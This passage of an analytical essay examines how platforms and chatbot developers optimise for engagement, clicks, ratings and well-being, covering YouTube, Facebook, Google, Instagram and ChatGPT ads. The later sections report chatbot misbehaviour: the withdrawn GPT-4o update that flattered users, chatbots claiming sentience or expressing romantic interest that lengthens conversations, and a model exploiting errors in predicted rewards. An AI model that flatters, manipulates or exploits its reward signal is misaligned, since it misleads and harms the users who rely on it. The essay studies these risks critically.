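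A recommendation algorithm can also affect the chronological feed, which is a problem for every audit that uses that feed as its baseline. If the algorithm recommends angry accounts and people follow them, those accounts also fill the chronological feed, and auditors attribute their posts to the user's own choice. People who have learned that anger gets attention will also write angrier posts, which appear in both feeds. The differences in the Twitter audit could therefore understate the algorithm's total influence.

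These experiments are evidence about attitudes, and a user who becomes more conservative or feels warmer towards her opponents isn't necessarily better or worse off. Some people would consider either change an improvement, and others would object to a platform causing it.

### Limits that people set for themselves

Economists can also test whether people want what they do online by letting them restrict their own future behaviour. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some participants to use social media less for a few weeks and gave some an app for limiting their own future screen time.

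People in the paid group still used social media less after the payments ended, which suggests that using it is partly a habit. People who could set limits also cut their use substantially, and they would have had no reason to set limits that stopped them if they were already spending exactly as much time as they wanted. The researchers fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

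This evidence fits the earlier model of an impulsive self and a reflective self, and it doesn't rely on survey answers. A person who sets a limit gives up something she will want later. But the method is sound only if she judges better when planning tomorrow's use than when using the app, and she may not. She may set a limit on Sunday out of guilt, then miss a conversation on Monday that she would have enjoyed.

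The 31% also concerns how long people use social media, not how platforms rank posts. Someone who wants to spend 69 minutes instead of 100 may still want an engagement-ranked feed for those 69 minutes. To attribute the other 31 minutes to the ranking, researchers would have to show that people set stricter limits, or regret more of their time, with an engagement-ranked feed than with another kind.

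Researchers can't tell from a fall in total time whether a new feed has removed minutes that users regret or minutes they value. Asking users about regret could help, but only if the questions were about particular sessions, since a person can regret her total time online and still be glad of most of what she read.

### Instagram's case for ranking

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters in Australia on 10 September 2026 that when people lose the ranked feed, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and their satisfaction also drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). His company profits from engagement, and the Australian government was consulting at the time on a law that would make platforms let users turn ranking off.

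The evidence for the claim about satisfaction came from Instagram's surveys. Infobae's *Director de Instagram afirma que los usuarios “acabarán saturados de contenido”* (2026) reports that, according to Mosseri, the company asks people every day how satisfied they are with Instagram overall and whether particular posts were worth their time. He said both measures fall steeply on a chronological feed but gave no exact figures. The reports omit how many people answered, whether Instagram had assigned them to the feeds at random and how long they had used those feeds.

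People who have just been switched from a familiar feed to a chronological one may dislike the change at first, so an early survey could make the chronological feed look worse than it is. But if the least satisfied people stop opening the app, they also stop answering its surveys, and the remaining answers make the chronological feed look better than it is.

Constantin objects that Mosseri is warning about the outcome the legislators want, since they regard time on the platform as the harm. This is a good answer to Mosseri's engagement figure, but not to his claim about satisfaction. People who find fewer posts worth their time are worse off by their own account, even if they also spend less time on the app.

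Mosseri's explanation is that the accounts that post most often take over a chronological feed. Schoon (2026), in *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*, quotes him as saying that creators "get drowned out" and friends even more so. Suppose a user follows 20 friends who each post once a day and five brands that each post ten times. Friends write 20 of the 70 posts, or 29%. If the brands respond to the chronological feed by posting twice as often, the friends' share falls to 17%. Posting more often would then get a brand more exposure, as a sensational title does under engagement ranking.

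If only one user switched to a chronological feed, brands would have little reason to post more. Mosseri called this a tension between what one person might want and what happens when everyone gets it, and he supposed that the few people who really want to turn the ranking off are happy with the result. His point is a good one, and it also limits what an experiment on a small share of users can show about a law that affects everyone.

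But crowding by brands only counts against sorting by time alone. It doesn't justify sorting by engagement, because a platform could limit how many posts from one account appear each day, or put friends first, without predicting what anyone will click on. It could also rank by the same "worth your time" answers that Mosseri cites. His evidence only compares Instagram's current feed with one sorted by time, which is among the simplest alternatives.

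Low use of the chronological option is also weak evidence of what people want. Mosseri guessed that take-up in Australia was in the low single digits and, Infobae reports, attributed this to people not knowing the option exists. The setting there also returns to the ranked feed each time someone reopens the app. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) reports that people still ask for a chronological feed of those they follow. They may be a small minority, as Mosseri believes, or may be imagining a feed full of friends rather than the one they would get.

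Mosseri's claim and the Twitter audit conflict less than they seem to. Twitter users also preferred the ranked feed overall, though only slightly, but they objected to its political posts. Instagram's surveys could likewise show a large overall advantage for ranking even if there were a category of posts that users would rather not see. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на Инстаграм* reports that Mosseri conceded that ranking ends up optimising too much for what the company can measure and too little for what is harder to measure.

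### Whether surveys measure welfare

Platforms already use surveys more than the debate suggests. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many companies train models to predict users' answers to survey questions about individual posts and use the predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can improve retention. Engagement still dominates, partly because survey answers are so scarce. A platform may record dozens of reactions from a user in an evening without surveying her at all.

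A survey gives people a chance to stop and think, which helps if the problem is that they click without thinking. But someone who says she wants more foreign news and then scrolls past all of it may need rest from a demanding job rather than lack willpower. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than answers because people can say they want something without giving anything up for it.

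Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Twitter users said whether they wanted to see more posts like the one shown, while Instagram asks whether a post was worth the user's time. A user could easily want more videos like a funny one she just watched, yet say it wasn't worth her time. Questions about single posts also don't measure the combined effect of many posts. A user may want each of ten posts about a war and still feel miserable after reading them all. Answers to Mosseri's question about overall satisfaction could reveal that, but not which post the ranker should remove.

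Participants in the Twitter audit had to consider roughly 20 posts in a survey lasting about half an hour. The researchers excluded participants who failed attention checks, but tired people may still have answered carelessly. On a real feed, participants would have skipped many of the posts without reading them.

Surveys are weakest when users don't know that something has gone wrong. A reader who believes a false headline about walking and blood pressure may say the article was well worth her time. Similarly, Claude users who were apparently misled gave their conversations above-average ratings.

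Training a ranker on survey answers would also change what the answers mean. A ranker that maximises predicted "yes" answers will favour any style that earns them, just as one trained on clicks favours any style that earns clicks. Judging by the feed that Milli and colleagues rebuilt, posts that flatter the reader's politics would probably do well. A platform that ranks by survey answers therefore needs to keep another measure out of training, such as the time limits users set for themselves, so that it can notice when people keep saying "yes" to a feed they are trying to use less.

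## Records from deployed platforms and chatbots

YouTube, Facebook and Google have each described how clicks misled them and what they measured instead. Their accounts concern real systems with huge audiences, but the companies chose what to report and rarely compared users with a control group. The accounts are good evidence of why companies stopped relying on clicks alone, but much weaker evidence that the new measures left users better off.

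### YouTube's move to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube designed its search results and suggested videos to drive views, so a video could gain exposure from people who clicked on it and left almost at once. YouTube's 2012 post *Why We Focus on Watch Time* gives "cleavage thumbnails" as an example of what this rewarded. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering director, explained the change to watch time to WNYC Studios by comparing it to shopping for a camera. A salesperson usually recommends the model that most people buy, but could give better advice if customers came back and said how much they liked their cameras.

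On 15 March 2012, according to Business Insider, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations. YouTube's later post *On YouTube's recommendation system* says that views immediately fell by 20%. But just as many people visited the site, and they watched for longer. By May the average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. That rise is weak evidence of the change's effect, because much else could have changed in a year. The sudden fall in views is more informative, because it suggests that many of the earlier clicks had depended on YouTube promoting videos that were good at getting clicks.

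The extra viewing doesn't show that people were happier with what they found, although YouTube took it as a sign that they were. In the earlier model of an impulsive and a reflective self, a user's sessions tripled in length while her benefit fell to zero. YouTube also said it aimed to increase viewing after the next video as well as during it. It was therefore already crediting its system for later behaviour, which is one of the four premises of Russell's argument, though it described no attempt to change anyone's tastes.

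Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, describe a later version of the ranker. According to The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), they give the same reason for avoiding clicks: ranking by CTR "often promotes deceptive videos that the user does not complete". Their method still trains on clicks and non-clicks, but it weights each click by the time the person then spent watching. The odds that the model learns for a video are therefore

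total minutes watched / number of impressions without a click

Most impressions don't end in a click, so this is close to the minutes watched per impression. Here is how four invented videos would compare:

| Video | Clicks per 1,000 impressions | Minutes per click | Minutes per 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading title | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| One-minute answer to a question | 80 | 1 | 80 |
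| Highlights of a match | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| Long video with the answer near the end | 40 | 12 | 480 |

For the match highlights, the learned odds would be 200/950, or 0.21, and the true average is 0.20 minutes per impression. The misleading title ranks first by clicks and last by watch time. But ranking by watch time also puts the long video well ahead of the short one that answers the question at once. In terms of the *c* × *v* comparison, YouTube had replaced the value of a click with the minutes watched after it.

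Some creators responded by making their videos longer to collect more watch time, and others made them shorter so that viewers would finish a larger share. YouTube told both groups that these tactics might backfire, because it was measuring how much a video added to the whole viewing session. This measure may have discouraged padding, but a session can also be longer than the viewer would like. In its later post, YouTube conceded that "not all watchtime is equal", and the post's writer admitted to staying up late watching random videos.

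YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts their time as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five. Few viewers answer, so YouTube trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings and tests it on survey answers kept out of training. This is a sensible check, but it covers only people who answer surveys, and they may differ from those who don't.

Surveys didn't solve the problem of false content either because, as YouTube acknowledged, someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore has human evaluators judge the accuracy and authority of news and information, and trains models to extend their judgements to other videos. It recommends videos classed as borderline less often, whatever viewers think of them.

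According to the post, when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. This is some evidence against the view that sensational content is simply what people want. A ranker that maximised watch time perfectly would already have demoted these videos. YouTube's ranker may have overestimated how long people would watch them, or failed to account for their effect on later visits.

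Outsiders have had little chance to check this. When Fortune (2019) asked about new quality metrics, YouTube declined to comment and didn't say whether it had abandoned watch time. Its help page, YouTube's *Recommendation System*, now lists two goals for the system, helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximising their long-term satisfaction. The system still uses clicks as one of its signals.

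Todd Beaupré, who directs growth and discovery at YouTube, said in an interview published on 1 September 2026 that no single metric is a good indicator of value, according to PPC Land. He said that some people keep watching a video only because they are waiting for a payoff that never comes. He also said that the weight of each signal varies between people, and for the same person over time. YouTube lets creators test titles against each other and picks the winner by watch time per impression, so a misleading title that wins clicks has less of an advantage than it had on Upworthy. But another YouTube employee conducted the interview, and Beaupré offered almost no data to support his account.

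### Facebook's rules against clickbait

Facebook had the same problem in its News Feed. *News Feed FYI* (2014) explains that clickbait got many clicks, so the feed showed it to more people and placed it higher. Yet in an initial survey, 80% of the time people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read an article. Facebook therefore began measuring how long people spent on an article before coming back to Facebook. It also compared clicks with how much people discussed and shared the article, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Facebook Explains How Their Spam Algorithm Will Fight Click Bait* (2014) describes.

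Digiday quickly pointed out that the new measure would count against a publisher even if a reader clicked on a match report, found the score in five seconds and left satisfied. Shares are also an imperfect check if, as Robertson and colleagues suggest, people share and click for different reasons.

Two years later, Facebook's *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (2016) reported that the change had helped but that publishers were still using clickbait and users were still complaining. This time the company judged the headlines themselves. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *You won't believe what Facebook is doing to clickbait headlines*, Facebook's staff labelled tens of thousands of headlines according to whether they withheld information needed to understand the article or exaggerated it. A classifier then learned to recognise similar wording, much as a spam filter does. Facebook's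 *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (2017) said that the penalty would end for publishers who stopped using clickbait headlines.

By August 2017, spammers on Facebook were using tricks that a headline filter can't catch. Some put fake play buttons on pictures so that people would click through to low-quality websites, and others posted still images as if they were videos. Fortune (2017) suggests that they did this because Facebook's algorithm heavily promoted video. Facebook then demoted both kinds of post.

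Each rule fixed a recognisable abuse, but Facebook always acted after the abuse had appeared. Immorlica and colleagues' model of creators predicts a similar pattern, because a platform that still rewards engagement gives creators a reason to find another low-effort way to get it. Meta, Facebook's owner, now also uses the daily surveys that Mosseri described, at least on Instagram.

### How Google measured people learning to ignore advertisements

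Google's work on search advertisements is much better evidence, because it used control groups. If a search engine shows more advertisements, people click on more of them at first, but if the advertisements are poor, people gradually learn to ignore them all. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) calls this "ads blindness". Good advertisements can have the opposite effect.

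Suppose an extra advertisement raises clicks by 10% at once but eventually makes people 12% less likely to click. Clicks then settle at 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968 of their original level, a loss of about 3%. If people complete 63% of their remaining change in habits every two months, clicks will still be about 7% up after two weeks and will not fall below their original level for nearly three months. A company that ends its tests after two weeks would keep the extra advertisement.

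Running the test for longer doesn't solve the problem, because the immediate effect of a change varies with the season and with other updates to the site, and these variations can be larger than the effect of what people have learned. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore compared groups that were seeing the same thing. In one design, they gave one group the new version for months and another group the old one, then switched both to the same version. Any remaining difference in clicks came from what people had learned.

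That method measures learning only at the end of the experiment, so Google added a group of browsers that changed every day. Each day, some browsers that had almost always had the old version got the new one, and Google compared them with browsers that had been getting the new version for weeks. Both groups saw the same kind of advertisements that day, so a difference in how often they clicked showed learning as it happened.

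*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that what people learned depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked on, including the pages the ads led to. In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to people's satisfaction after a click. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years and reported benefits for both users and the business.

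In this case, Google's interests coincided with its users' once it looked far enough ahead. But Google was still measuring willingness to click on advertisements, and people can willingly click on advertisements that do them no good. To avoid a three-month study for every change, Google also built a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term measures of quality. Hohnhold and colleagues had few studies to train it on, and they left out changes to the appearance of advertisements because these were harder to understand. Optimising the model's predictions could therefore favour changes whose long-term harm it can't predict.

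### Advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI is building an advertising business that resembles Google's. On 9 February 2026 it began showing ads below ChatGPT's answers, at $60 per thousand impressions. Within ten weeks the price had fallen as low as $25 in some cases, and in April advertisers could start bidding $3 to $5 per click instead, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* in The Next Web. OpenAI described the change in May in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), and argued that a click can be a meaningful sign that an ad was relevant and helped someone.

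If OpenAI charged the full bids, it would need between 12 and 20 clicks per thousand impressions to earn the original $60. When it charged by impression, it earned the same whether or not anyone clicked, but it earns nothing from a pay-per-click advertisement that nobody clicks. It therefore now has a direct reason to predict who will click.

By late October 2026, advertisers could also ask the system to look for people likely to buy something or sign up. OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* and OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describe these options:

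| Advertiser's choice | What delivery aims for | What the advertiser pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Views | Reach | Impressions |
| Clicks | Clicks | Clicks |
| Conversions, billed by click | Conversions after a click | Clicks |
| Conversions, billed by impression | Conversions after a click or a view | Impressions |

OpenAI chooses among eligible advertisements with what it calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. It hasn't published the formula, but in a common version the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, such as predicted click-through rate (CTR). If one advertiser bids $5 per click and has a 1% predicted CTR, its score is 5 cents per impression. Another that bids $3 and has a 2% predicted CTR scores 6 cents and wins. The winner pays only enough to match the runner-up's score, which is $2.50 per click.

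Optimising for conversions instead of clicks can make a misleading advertisement less attractive. Suppose an advertiser will pay up to $50 for a sale and 4% of those who click are likely to buy, so a click is worth $2. A misleading version that gets twice as many clicks but a quarter as many sales per click would win if the system ranked advertisements only by clicks, but it would be worth half as much per impression.

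Counting purchases by people who merely saw an advertisement creates a different problem, because some of them would have bought the product anyway. OpenAI tells advertisers that they will get fewer conversions if they pay by the click. Counting fewer kinds of conversion could explain part of that gap. To find out how many sales an advertisement caused, OpenAI would need to withhold it from a random group of people who would otherwise have seen it.

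OpenAI uses bids and predictions to choose among advertisements that advertisers have supplied, while a separate model writes ChatGPT's answer above them. This does not mean that OpenAI trains the answers on clicks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the day of the launch that the company would not accept money to influence answers, and OpenAI repeats that answers "stay independent". A model whose answers were trained on advertising clicks might learn to describe someone's old mattress as a cause of her back pain because that answer made her more likely to click on the mattress advertisement underneath.

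Advertising could still affect ChatGPT's answers even if the model were never trained on clicks. If OpenAI compared two versions and released the one that earned more from ads, it could select for answers that lead to clicks. A company can similarly select for long-term effects by choosing among rankers that each optimise only for short-term results. A useful promise that answers are independent of advertising would cover how the company chooses its models as well as how it trains them.

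The advertising system also uses unusually personal information, drawn from the current conversation and, if the user has allowed it, other signals from her use of ChatGPT. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned on the day of the launch and warned that the company risked following Facebook's path. OpenAI says that advertisers don't see conversations and that its safeguards are designed to keep advertisements away from sensitive ones. It doesn't show advertisements to people it identifies as under 18 or to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers.

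### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days after users complained that the model praised and agreed with them too much. OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on another kind of user feedback, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

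A new reward can make flattering answers more common even when the old reward still outweighs it. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the original model is equally likely to give either. With β at 0.1, the reweighting formula makes about 5% of answers flattering. Adding a reward from ratings that scores the flattering answer 0.2 higher raises that share to about 27%, although the candid answer still has the higher total score.

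OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Their approval is only limited reassurance, because people who give flattering answers a thumbs-up will probably also favour them in a live trial. OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, quote OpenAI's admission that it had not treated the problem as a reason to block the launch.

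Users rate an answer after reading it, so ratings, unlike clicks, can penalise answers that promised more than they delivered. But ratings may not penalise flattery, because users may enjoy the flattery itself. Users also usually rate an answer before they have acted on its advice. If a chatbot tells someone that his business plan is brilliant, he can rate the answer immediately but may not find out for a year that it was wrong.

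The withdrawal is strong evidence that a major developer can release a sycophantic model despite its usual tests. It is less clear how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and published no comparison with a model trained without the ratings. The experiments with simulated thumbs-up ratings isolate the effect of ratings better, but in a much more artificial setting.

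### Romantic messages and longer conversations

A company could also reward a chatbot for keeping people talking. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what that might favour. The study covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled each message for 28 features, such as romantic interest or a claim by the chatbot to be sentient. On a sample, its labels matched the researchers' own 78% of the time.

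The researchers then used each feature to predict how many messages remained in the conversation, adjusting for the message's position. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient.

Romantic messages may not have caused the extra length. Someone might have practical conversations of about 14 messages and intimate ones of about 200. If romantic messages appear only in the intimate ones, they will predict longer conversations even if none of them kept her talking. Moore and colleagues accept that romantic messages could either promote heavy use or result from it. But they found that the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within three messages of the user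 doing so, which suggests that it was at least responding to the user's interest.

The sample also can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers sought out people who had been harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion. The number who expressed romantic interest is uncertain too, since the paper gives it as 19 in one place and 15 in another.

A reward model trained on these logs to predict conversation length would still learn to score romantic messages highly, whatever the cause of the correlation. Suppose the reward is the natural logarithm of the predicted number of remaining messages. Doubling that number adds about 0.69 to the reward, and with β at 0.1 the reweighting formula multiplies the odds of a romantic message by about 1,000. A style that began in one answer in a thousand would end up in about half. If romantic messages don't really prolong conversations,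 the chatbot would become more romantic without being used more. The company might discover the mistake if it then retrained on the new conversations.

This is a prediction about a reward that no company is known to have used. Moore and colleagues note that chatbot providers often say they don't optimise for time spent, and the logs contain no information about how the models were trained. Vecchione and colleagues describe chatbots as optimised for engagement, but their evidence comes from the experiences of 18 people who used chatbots for emotional support, which reveal little about training.

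Those experiences are a good reason not to treat long conversations as harmful in themselves. Participants described dependency and one-sided validation, but also quick, cheap help and a place to talk without feeling judged. Several had stopped seeing a therapist because they couldn't afford it. A long conversation can mean that a chatbot is exploiting a user's loneliness or relieving it, or that the user has nobody else to talk to late at night.

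### Training chatbots for well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that providers should offer at least one mode trained for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next answer. Users would choose whether to turn it on. They could ask the chatbot to act as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to explain its objections, and the user could overrule it.

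The proposal avoids one obvious mistake of the GPT-4o update, which was to treat immediate approval as success. It would reward outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals, which become visible only days or weeks later. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes training hard. A thumbs-up applies to one reply, but if someone exchanges 300 messages with a chatbot in a month and then answers one question about regret, the developer has to work out which messages that answer reflects, and many may be unrelated to it.

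YouTube had too few survey answers, so it predicted them. A chatbot developer could do the same, but a language model trained on those predictions could learn to exploit their errors, as AdLlama did with predicted clicks. The language model would also have far more scope to raise its score than a video ranker, because it writes new text instead of choosing among existing videos.

Rewarding later outcomes could also revive Russell's worry about long horizons. A chatbot rewarded for low regret next month could give better advice, or it could persuade a user that a bad decision had been a good one. It could help her make progress towards her goals or talk her into easier ones. Anderson and colleagues want the chatbot to explain itself and leave the user in control, which should help her resist obvious pressure but would help less if she had come to agree with the chatbot. Developers would need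 some outcomes that the chatbot can't easily change by talking, such as whether she passed an exam.

Letting people choose the mode avoids forcing advice on them, but the people who most need a candid chatbot may be the least likely to turn it on. It also makes it misleading to compare people who use the mode with people who don't, because those who choose a coach probably already want to change. A provider could instead offer the mode to a random half of users and compare everyone in that half with everyone in the other. If a fifth of those offered the mode accepted, and it raised their well-being by five points, the average for the whole half would rise by one point. Dividing that one point by the share who accepted would give the five-point benefit, provided the offer itself had no effect on people who turned it down.
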